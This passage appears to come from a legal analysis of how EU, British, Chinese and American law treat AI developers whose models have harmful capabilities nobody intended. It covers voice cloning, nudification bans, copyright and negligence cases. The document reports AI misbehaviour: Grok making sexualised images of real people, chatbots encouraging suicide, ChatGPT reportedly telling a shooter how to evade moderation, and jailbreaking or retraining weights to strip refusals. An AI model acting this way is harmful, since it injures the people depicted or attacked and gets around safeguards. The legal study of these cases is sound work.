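One view is that these laws draw the line in the right place. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a singer's voice can ask her first, whereas the developer of a general model would have to ask everyone whose voice a user might want. A general model can also help a film company dub a consenting actor into Portuguese, or recreate the voice of someone who has lost theirs to illness. A ban on all tools capable of cloning voices would put those uses at risk. Both laws also let the singer sue a person who knowingly publishes a fake recording.

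The opposing view is that the laws don't reach the general model, which is the main source of the ability to clone voices. That model has learned how human voices work, and fine-tuning only adapts it to one of them. If the singer gets one fine-tuned version withdrawn, a stranger can make another from the same model and the same songs, perhaps in an afternoon. Neither law gives the company best placed to make cloning harder a reason to do so, for example by requiring a recording of the person giving consent. Under the federal bill, the company could see from its own records that thousands of users were imitating singers without permission and still rely on the safe harbour.

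The first view becomes less persuasive as turning a general model into the harmful tool takes less work. If someone has to collect recordings and deliberately train the model on them, that person is a sensible defendant. But Microsoft researchers showed in 2023 that a model called VALL-E could imitate a voice from a three-second sample. A user of such a model doesn't need a fine-tuned version, so there may be no supplier in between to sue, only the developer and the user. The hospital is in the same position, since the stranger who attacked it used the general model without modifying it.

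Congress once regulated a general-purpose copying machine without regard to its purpose, in section 1201 itself. The section generally does not require electronics makers to design their products to respond to copy protection, but it makes an exception for video recorders. Since 2000, it has barred anyone from selling a new VHS recorder for home use in the United States unless the recorder responds to a particular copy-control signal. This requirement is close to the jamming circuit that Justice Blackmun had suggested for the Betamax. Congress let copyright owners use the signal to protect rented films and pay-per-view broadcasts, but not to stop people from taping ordinary free television.

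## What do Europe, Britain and China ask instead?

EU and Chinese law give more weight than American law to what a company should have foreseen and what it did about it. Under the EU's new ban on "nudification", for example, a company can break the law with a system it never meant for that use. British law relies more on purpose, and in one respect it is more lenient toward toolmakers than American law. But a British judge has held an AI developer responsible for outputs that nobody at the company wanted.

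### Intended purpose in the AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, most AI products did one job. The draft sorted them by risk, based largely on each product's "intended purpose". For example, it classed a program for ranking job applicants as high-risk, but not a spam filter. The Act still uses the term. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter II* shows that a system's intended purpose is whatever the provider, the company that puts it on the market under its own name, specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

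A chatbot that can rank job applicants, write poems and repair software does not fit this scheme, because its provider has no particular purpose to specify. Under the draft, the strict rules would mostly have fallen on whoever adapted the chatbot to a high-risk use. That might be a small recruitment firm that had never seen the training data and could not test the underlying model. The provider could have stayed out of the high-risk category by carefully wording its description of what the chatbot was for.

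Lawmakers dealt with this in stages. In December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the member states agreed on a version that extended some high-risk rules to general-purpose systems. It exempted any provider that had in good faith excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions, so the provider's stated purpose could still determine whether those rules applied. The European Parliament proposed separate duties for the underlying models in June 2023, and the final Act of June 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), has a chapter on them. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its abilities, as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

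Providers of these models must document them, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that they are as capable as the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about 500 times the amount at which GPT-3's scores on arithmetic problems jumped. The provider must test such a model, including by attacking its safeguards, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents.

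The Act's preamble names offensive hacking ability among the risks to consider. If the company in the hospital case had trained a model above the threshold and offered it in Europe, it would have had to look for that ability even if it had never intended the model to have it. The threshold is crude because a model trained with less computation may have the same ability, but the Commission can also designate a smaller model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The hospital would receive none of this money and would have to seek compensation under other rules, such as the EU Product Liability Directive.

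Intended purpose still governs the high-risk categories. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed most of those rules, which the Commission had drafted first, to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A provider's wording also still affects its duties. If a company turns another provider's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally hand over documentation and help with testing, unless it had clearly specified that the system was not to be changed in that way.

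### Grok and the ban on nudification

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the edited pictures publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X first limited the feature to paying subscribers, then announced in mid-January that it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes.

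Britain responded by bringing into force an offence of creating, or asking someone to create, an intimate image of a person without their consent, as the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) recounts. That offence targets the person who wants the image. The EU also targeted the tools, with a ban that Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) traces to the outrage over Grok.

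A ban based on purpose would easily cover the many websites that exist only to undress people in photographs, but Grok is harder to cover. It also answers questions and writes software, so xAI could have said that undressing people was not its purpose. Ireland supported banning systems that "enable" such content, according to comments collected by the Council of the European Union. Read literally, that would cover almost any capable image editor. Finland opposed adding any prohibitions because they might delay the rest of the amendments. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

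The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. A provider may not put such a system on the market if either of these is true:

1. Producing the material is the system's intended purpose.
2. The system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

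The ban therefore depends either on purpose or on capability combined with missing safeguards. Capability alone is not enough, and the preamble states that providers may continue to develop such capabilities. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, concludes that the ban covers general-purpose image, video and audio generators if their providers fail to put reasonable safeguards in place.

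Under the second ground, a provider gains little by showing that it did not intend the capability. It would have to show that users could not reproduce the images, or that nobody could reasonably have foreseen them, which will be difficult for any company selling an image editor now that people have used Grok to make such images. A model is illegal, however many harmless pictures it makes, if anyone can easily use it to undress a neighbour in a photo and the provider has done too little to stop them. In a copyright case under *Cox*, by contrast, a large number of harmless pictures would be almost enough to show that the service was not tailored to infringement.

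Much will depend on how effective the safeguards have to be. The ban requires them to "reliably prevent" the material. The preamble is less strict and allows measures that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. If people make a million attempts and a filter stops 99.9% of them, a thousand images still get through. A regulator might doubt that this is reliable prevention, even if the provider could call it a sufficient reduction.

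AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group, had argued during negotiations that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems. It was especially concerned about open-source developers. The final text adopts part of this position. Safeguards protect a provider only if they take account of foreseeable attempts to get around them, such as rewording a prompt, and the provider responds when it learns that someone has succeeded. It is less clear what happens if someone downloads a model's weights and retrains them until the refusals disappear. That may count as a "significant technical modification" even when it is cheap, but the text does not define the phrase.

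Developers who publish only weights can also argue that the ban does not cover them, because it applies to AI systems and the AI Act treats a model by itself as a component of a system. However, the preamble mentions open-source releases when it discusses which corrective measures are reasonable, so lawmakers evidently expected the ban to cover some such releases.

The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban took effect on 2 December. Penalties can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU that afternoon. The ten sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of such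 tools. The purpose of these sites is clear, so their continued availability is a failure of enforcement rather than of the legal test.

### Britain's "made or adapted" offences

Britain chose a test that depends much more on purpose. Part 5 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt anything "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images. Possessing or supplying such a thing is also an offence, whether it is a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

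The government had in mind offenders who take an ordinary image model, train it further on abuse images or on pictures of one child, and sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, discovered a web page linking to models that could reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims. The images were already illegal, but the government told the House of Lords in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) that the fine-tuned models were not.

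Unlike the American statutes on forbidden tools, the offence is not limited by the word "primarily", so a prosecutor could try to argue that a general image model is made for every use it can serve, including making abuse images. The Home Office rejects that reading in its *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), which says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse images. The factsheet doesn't bind a court, but the offence's words "for use for" support the Home Office's reading, since a developer that never wanted a capability can hardly have made the model for it.

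Suppliers of a tool that does qualify have less protection. They must prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was, rather than the prosecution having to prove that they knew. This defence does not cover anyone who made or adapted the tool. A website that stores users' files is not liable if it did not know it was hosting such a tool and removed it promptly on finding out.

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but in August the official text still marked this offence as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. No start date is known. Some other parts of the Act took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). A separate offence, under the heading *Purported intimate image generators*, covers making, adapting or supplying nudification tools. It appears to be in force already, because another DWF briefing lists intimate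 images and image generators among the changes that have taken effect.

The Act also addresses a problem for honest developers. Testing whether a model can produce abuse images may require making it produce one, which is a crime. According to a memorandum published by UK Parliament, companies were either legally blocked from such testing or ran a significant legal risk, so they could not tell when their safeguards failed. In November 2025, the government proposed a testing defence, set out in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025). It would also cover tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

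The defence lets a minister authorise suitable organisations by regulations, but no such regulations are known so far. Without them, a developer has a legal excuse for not knowing what its model can do. The preamble to the EU's ban addresses the same problem by treating compliance testing as a legitimate use where national law provides a defence.

An older British law fits the hospital case better than any of these. The Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply a program or data "believing that it is likely to be used" for breaking into computers, even if the supplier doesn't want that to happen. A company that found before launch that its model could hack might well believe that one customer in a million would use it this way. Not every such company would be treated as a criminal, because under official guidance, prosecutors deciding whom to charge consider, among other things, whether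 the supplier developed the article primarily for computer crime and whether people widely use it for legitimate purposes.

### Cassette decks and watermarks

Britain's leading case on toolmakers' liability is *CBS Songs v. Amstrad* (1988). Amstrad sold a cassette recorder with two decks, which copied tapes at high speed. Its advertisements told customers they could copy their favourite cassettes, and a footnote warned that some copying required permission. Record companies sued because many buyers would obviously copy music without permission.

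The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, asked whether Amstrad had "authorised" the copying, which meant granting or claiming to grant the right to copy. Lord Templeman held that Amstrad had given buyers the power to copy but not the right. He also held that inducement must generally be directed at an individual infringer and bring about a particular infringement, so advertising to the public was not enough. This is narrower than the *Grokster* rule, which does not require encouragement aimed at a particular infringer. Amstrad won even though it had deliberately built and promoted the copying function, so a developer whose model acquired a similar ability by accident should be safer still.

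An online service is more exposed to liability. In a 2010 case about Newzbin, a site that indexed pirated films, a High Court judge found that the operator had authorised its members' copying. He considered the operator's control over the site, its failure to install a filter, and the way it had organised the index around films.

The High Court ruled on an AI model in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* on 4 November 2025. Getty, which licenses photographs, abandoned its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability had trained Stable Diffusion in Britain. It also dropped its copyright claim about outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into Britain. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that an infringing copy could be intangible, like a file, but that the model's weights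 did not qualify because they did not store Getty's photographs. She gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025, so the ruling may be overturned.

Getty had a small success on trade marks. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with garbled Getty or iStock watermarks, because the training data contained so many watermarked photographs. Stability argued that users were responsible for what they generated. The judge disagreed because Stability had trained the model, offered it to the public, and could have filtered the watermarks out of the training data. She found infringement in a few instances and called her findings extremely limited in scope.

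Nobody had wanted the watermarks, and they made the pictures worse, but Stability was still liable because trade mark infringement requires no intent. The case is the clearest British example of a developer being held liable for an unintended capability, although it concerned the developer's own use of the marks, not a crime committed by someone else.

### What a diligent company would have done

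In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice decided when a platform is responsible for copyright material that its users upload illegally. A music producer had sued YouTube over recordings of the singer Sarah Brightman, and the publisher Elsevier had sued Cyando, which ran the file-hosting service Uploaded. The judges held that an operator is responsible only if it contributes in some way beyond providing the platform, even though users could not share anything without it.

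Some of the ways they listed resemble American inducement, such as promoting illegal sharing or offering tools specifically intended for it. But a platform can also be liable if it learns of a specific illegal file and doesn't remove it promptly. It can also be liable if it knows, or ought to know, that users are generally sharing protected works illegally and fails to adopt the technical measures expected of "a reasonably diligent operator". Under *Grokster* and *Cox*, neither failure is enough by itself to make a platform liable. A separate EU directive now sets stricter rules for the largest sharing platforms, so the decision matters mainly for other services.

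If a court applied this reasoning to the hospital's claim, the developer's general knowledge would matter much more than it does in America. Once a monthly report showed that several dozen unidentified users were breaking into networks, the company would have to take reasonable steps against them, even though it had never aimed to give the model that ability. But the judges were interpreting copyright law and did not have to decide whether the same approach should apply to hacking.

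In Germany, GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos". OpenAI argued that its models did not store particular texts and that users were responsible for the outputs because they typed the prompts. The Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments on 11 November 2025, a week after the *Getty* judgment. It held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this was itself a form of copying, the opposite of what the British judge had held about Stable Diffusion's weights.

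The court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs. GEMA had asked for a song's lyrics in simple prompts that did not contain them, so the text came from the model. Because OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and run the service, the court treated it as a direct infringer and did not need to decide whether it had encouraged anyone to infringe. OpenAI could appeal.

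Under German copyright law, a court can order an infringer to stop without finding any fault, but damages require intent or negligence. A developer therefore can't avoid an injunction by showing that it didn't intend the model's capability. That defense could defeat a claim for damages if the developer also had no reason to expect the problem, but the court found OpenAI at least negligent. Asking for lyrics is also much simpler than attacking a hospital. The stranger who attacked the hospital chose a victim and directed the model against it, which gives a court more reason to treat the attack as his act.

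### Ultraman in Hangzhou

Chinese courts have dealt with the fine-tuned models that are easiest to judge separately under American law, but they have focused on the platform that hosts them. A company in Hangzhou ran a site where users could upload pictures, train a small add-on to an image model and share it. Some users trained add-ons on Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and others used them to make new pictures of him. The holder of the Chinese rights to Ultraman sued the company.

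The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled in 2024 that the platform had not infringed directly, because its users had supplied the pictures and trained the add-ons, but held it liable for assisting them. Under China's Civil Code, an online service shares liability if it knows or should know of a user's infringement and fails to take necessary measures. Ultraman is famous, the models were easy to find on the site, and the platform made money from the service, so the judges concluded it should have noticed the infringement. They ordered it to pay 30,000 yuan, about $4,000, and a higher court upheld the decision that December.

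The platform lost because it should have known what users had added and could have acted, even though it had not designed anything to draw Ultraman. The judges did not have to decide whether the maker of the general image model would also have been liable. A Guangzhou court came closer to that question in an earlier Ultraman case, when it held a company directly liable for pictures its AI service produced, although the company had obtained the underlying model from another firm. The court criticised the company for having no complaints system and for failing to warn users, and ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan.

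### The answers compared

The table assumes that the developer or platform did not aim for the harmful capability.

| Rule or case | Question asked | Answer | Is it a defence that the capability was unintended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | How capable is the model? | The most capable need testing and risk reduction | No |
| EU nudification ban | Was this the purpose, or was it foreseeable and poorly guarded against? | Illegal in either case | Only if it was also unforeseeable or well guarded against |
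| British offence on child abuse image tools | Did someone make or adapt the tool for this use? | Up to five years in prison, once in force | Probably yes |
| Computer Misuse Act | Did the supplier intend criminal use or believe it likely? | A crime in either case | Not if the supplier later came to believe it |
| *Amstrad* | Did the seller authorise or procure the copying? | No | Not needed, since even a deliberate copying function was lawful |
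| *Getty*, copyright | Do the weights store the photographs? | No | Irrelevant |
| *Getty*, trade marks | Who is responsible for the watermarks? | The developer, in a few instances | No |
| *YouTube and Cyando* | Did the platform do more than host, or ignore what it should have dealt with? | Liable if so | Not once it ought to know of the infringement |
| *GEMA* | Did the developer or the user reproduce the lyrics? | The developer | Not against an injunction, possibly against damages |
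| Ultraman, Hangzhou | Should the platform have known and acted? | Yes | Not once it should have known |

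## Which existing liability rules do not depend on purpose?

Several rules in American law can make a developer liable without proof that it wanted anyone to do harm. Vicarious liability depends on control and profit, direct liability on who committed the wrong, negligence on whether the developer took reasonable care, and product liability on whether the design was defective. Negligence fits the hospital's case best, but most AI cases so far concern people harmed by their own use of a chatbot, not strangers whom a user attacked.

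### Control and profit

*Cox* left the conditions for vicarious liability unchanged: a user infringes, the defendant has the right and ability to stop the infringement, and the defendant profits directly from it. A company that hosts a model may well meet the last two conditions if users pay for access, as Atkinson and Morrison argue in *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), because it can probably add guardrails against infringing outputs. A company that publishes its model's weights can't block users' requests because it doesn't see them, and if the download is free, it earns nothing from those users.

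Some claims have failed on the first condition. In February 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed authors' vicarious liability claims against OpenAI (Akin Gump, *More Allegations Against OpenAI Dismissed*, 2024). The authors had not pointed to any output substantially similar to their books, so there was no infringement by users for which OpenAI could be liable.

The authors suing NVIDIA failed on the other two requirements. They had not shown that NVIDIA could police its customers as the operator of a centralised service could. They also had to show that access to The Pile was a "draw" for customers, but Loeb & Loeb note that the judge found only conclusory allegations of this. Customers might have wanted the toolkit for its other contents. Having many lawful uses therefore helps a developer here too, because the more reasons people have to buy a product, the harder it is to show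 that infringement attracted them.

Vicarious liability doesn't help the hospital much, because in ordinary tort law it mainly makes employers liable for what their employees do at work, and the stranger who attacked the hospital was a customer, not an employee.

### Who made the copy or the statement?

Direct copyright infringement requires neither intent nor knowledge. Atkinson and Morrison put statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A developer's best argument against liability is often that the user made the copy.

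That answer worked for the cable company Cablevision in 2008. Its customers could record programmes on machines on the company's premises, and the federal appeals court in New York held that the customer who ordered a recording had made it. The comparison applies less well to an AI model, because Cablevision's customer picked a particular programme to copy, whereas someone who asks an image generator for a superhero swinging between buildings, and gets Spider-Man, hasn't chosen to copy anything.

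Developers have even more trouble blaming users for false statements. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google for defamation over its AI's statements about him, and in July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the case (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). A German court rejected a company's argument that its own chatbot was a third party, and ordered the company to stop making the false claims. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice because the issue was new (DLA Piper, 2026).

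Direct liability can still require fault. An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The radio host Mark Walters lost his defamation case against OpenAI in 2025 partly because he did not prove either.

Direct liability is of little use to the hospital, because a court would most naturally treat the break-in as the stranger's own act.

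### The price of a safeguard

To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by acting unreasonably, and thereby caused an injury. In one of Atkinson and Morrison's examples, a plaintiff claims that a developer lacked reasonable guardrails, so its model gave someone harmful information that he used to hurt others.

*United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the burden of a precaution (*B*), the probability of an accident (*P*) and the size of the loss (*L*). An owner fails to take reasonable care if it omits a precaution for which *B* is less than *P* × *L*.

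Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance each year that someone will use its model to cause a $1 billion loss. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. The expected annual loss would fall from $20 million to $10 million, twice what the safeguard costs, so leaving it out looks careless. The developer would break even if the safeguard cut the chance to 1.5%. If it cut the chance only to 1.6%, it would save $4 million, less than it costs, and a reasonable company could do without it.

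The burden must include the lawful uses that the safeguard would block. If a filter also refused requests worth $7 million a year to security consultants, its total cost would be $12 million, more than it saves. A court would not count the millions of people who use the model to summarise leases, because the filter would not affect them, although their use is the developer's main defence under the substantial non-infringing use test.

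The formula does not include the developer's purpose, so a company that intended its model to have the hacking ability and one that discovered the ability before release would be judged on the same figures. A company that never knew about the ability would have a defence only if reasonable testing would not have revealed it. In practice, nobody can measure a 2% chance of a catastrophe, so a jury would be judging opposing experts' rough estimates.

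The company also could not simply reply that its competitors had no such filter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios then, but he wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

### Duty, causation and the stranger's crime

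People generally owe others a duty not to create unreasonable risks of physical harm, but they have no general duty to protect a stranger from somebody else. The hospital would argue that the company created the risk by releasing the model, while the company would argue that it only failed to stop a criminal.

*Weirum v. RKO* (1975) supports the hospital. A Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's highest court held the station liable to the driver's family because it had created the risk and reckless driving was a foreseeable response.

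*Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) supports the company. New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns to take care in marketing and distributing their guns. The court thought the manufacturers too remote from the victims, since a gun passed through several hands before reaching the criminal. The developer of a hosted model deals with the attacker directly, which makes *Hamilton* easier to distinguish. A developer that published its weights would have a stronger argument that *Hamilton* protects it.

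Courts are also much more willing to compensate physical injury than purely financial loss. In 2019, for example, California's highest court refused to let local businesses recover income they had lost because of a huge gas leak. The patients whose treatment the attack interrupted might therefore have a stronger negligence claim than the hospital.

The stranger's crime does not automatically excuse the company. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a third person's act, even a criminal one, does not protect a defendant if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A break-in therefore does not excuse a company that should have installed a filter against break-ins. It is usually enough that the company should have foreseen this kind of harm. The hospital need not show that anyone foresaw this attacker, this target or the particular software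 flaw, so the company gains little by describing its model's ability narrowly.

Causation may be the harder problem. A plaintiff must show that the missing safeguard would more likely than not have stopped this attack. The safeguard in the example halves the risk, so it would presumably have stopped one attack in two, and an even chance is not enough. The developer could therefore be careless by Hand's formula and still win every case. If the developer hosts the model, the hospital can obtain the attacker's requests and run them through the missing filter to see whether it would have stopped this attack. If the attacker used downloaded weights, there may be no record to test. The developer will also argue that the attacker would have used a rival's model instead, and this argument gets stronger as more companies release similarly capable models.

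### Was the design defective?

Product liability for a defective design depends on the product rather than the maker's conduct. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Many states also require the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design, a practical change that would have reduced the foreseeable risk. This analysis is close to Hand's calculation. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

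California accepts either test. In *Barker v. Lull* (1978), its highest court also shifted part of the burden of proof. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That would help a plaintiff who knows little about how a company built its model.

Hacking and programming draw on much the same skill, so the alternative design will usually be a safeguard. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI already had a safeguard that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. Similarly, the hospital could point to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos,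 which are the same model with different safeguards.

The consumer-expectation test fits the hospital's case less well. California has let bystanders sue over defective products since 1969, so the hospital would not need to have bought the model. But courts there reserve the test for products whose safety ordinary users can judge from everyday experience, and most users have no settled view of how good a coding model should be at breaking into networks.

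In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI reintroduces purpose as a defence. It blames the death on Adam's "misuse" and "unintended use" of ChatGPT, among other things, and cites terms that forbid using it for self-harm (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). But product liability generally excuses a manufacturer only for misuse it could not reasonably have foreseen. OpenAI also pleaded that the misuse was unforeseeable, though its terms are some evidence that it had foreseen this use.

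### Is a chatbot a product?

These tests apply only to products, and courts have long held that ideas are not products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people nearly died after relying on an encyclopaedia to choose which mushrooms to eat. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the publisher was not liable for a defective product, because the fault was in the book's information. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software might be similar. An AI model could fall on either side, since it can provide information and also perform tasks such as operating a computer.

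*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent ruling on a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*, killed himself. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando allowed most of her claims to proceed. She concluded that the app can be a product when a claim arises from defects in the app itself, but not when the claim concerns the ideas the app expresses (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, 2025). A Florida court made the same distinction in 2022 for the ride-hailing app Lyft (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026).

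The slides *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* record that Judge Conway refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025, and the parties settled in January 2026. No appeals court reviewed her ruling, and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

The line she drew is hard to apply. If a chatbot encourages a boy to kill himself, his family can describe the fault as a missing safety feature or as a harmful sentence. In a May 2026 motion in a father's suit over his son's suicide, Google argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable for product liability at all (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). An attack on a network should be easier to classify, because the hospital's complaint is about working code, not anyone's opinions.

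Courts in California have split over whether product liability law applies to social media platforms. A state judge held that the platforms are not products but let negligence claims proceed. A federal judge, in her *Order granting and denying in part*, considered the platforms' features separately and let some product claims proceed. In March 2026, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, a state jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. The jury never considered a product claim, so a plaintiff who fails to show that something is a product may still win in negligence.

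The Raines' case is now part of a larger group. In February 2026 the state court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No ruling is known in those cases on whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it is defective.

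### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred Garcia's suit. Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech" at that stage. She left the question open, so the company could have raised the defence again later. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that words that answer a user's questions are speech, whatever produced them.

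The critics are probably right that much of what chatbots write deserves some protection as speech, if only because users have a right to receive it, but that protection would not end these cases. In *Weirum*, the radio station's broadcasts were obviously speech, and the court still held the station liable for the death they led to.

Under a speech defence, however, a plaintiff might still have to prove intent. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a contract killer had followed a published manual for hit men. The appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher for aiding the murders, relying heavily on the publisher's concession that it had intended to help criminals. If courts treated a model's instructions like a book's, a developer without that intent would have a much stronger defence. The hospital would answer that the model did much more than publish a manual, because it wrote and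 ran code against the hospital's network.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is a separate defence that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. It protects a forum from liability for its users' posts, but it does not protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. The law professor Ryan Calo told Daily Journal that Section 230 does not apply to ChatGPT's output because OpenAI is the publisher. A developer could respond that its model only recombines what other people wrote. Houston Harbaugh's *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters* treats whether ChatGPT authors its output or synthesises existing material as the central issue in the Raines' case.

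Calo's argument is stronger. The stranger supplied only a request, and the attack code did not exist until the model wrote it. Plaintiffs can also base their claims on design. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 did not bar the state's claims over Instagram's allegedly addictive features, because the alleged harm came from the platform's design and not from users' posts (summarized in Law360's *Mealey's Cyber Tech & E-Commerce*, 2026). Judge Conway did not decide the issue in *Garcia*. OpenAI has raised it against the Raines, but no court is known to have ruled on it in that case.

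### When the user hurts somebody else

Garcia's son and Adam Raine were users. Most of the other suits also concern users, including many of those in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), which lists eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October. A user has a direct relationship with the company, and no criminal's act comes between the product and the injury. Even a complete victory for the Raines would not settle what a developer owes to the hospital.

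A few suits come closer, including *Lyons v. OpenAI*, in which the estate alleges that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and then himself. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause that case while related state cases went ahead, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling was procedural and did not decide what OpenAI owed the mother.

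The families' negligence claims in the Tumbler Ridge cases rely partly on *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976). In *Tarasoff*, a patient told a university therapist that he planned to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's highest court held that the therapist-patient relationship can create a duty to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. OpenAI denies having any such special duty to warn, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), which cites court filings that became public in less redacted form on 7 December.

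OpenAI could reasonably object that a therapist has professional training and a limited number of patients, and that a company required to report every alarming conversation would send the police many false alarms. The comparison is stronger if, as the families allege, specialist staff had already judged one user's threat credible. However, *Tarasoff* involved a particular victim, and public accounts don't make clear whether the shooter had named one.

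The families need not rely only on the failure to warn. According to earlier press reports, ChatGPT told the shooter how to avoid OpenAI's moderation and how to make a 3D-printed gun. OpenAI says the plaintiffs are quoting selectively, and that ChatGPT refused her more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. Those figures suggest that the safeguards often worked, but also that OpenAI's systems had an unusual number of chances to detect her. Judge Jacqueline Corley has ordered the release of most of the chat records, but no decision on the negligence claims is known.

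OpenAI makes a similar argument in a widow's suit over the Florida State University shooting. In its motion, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

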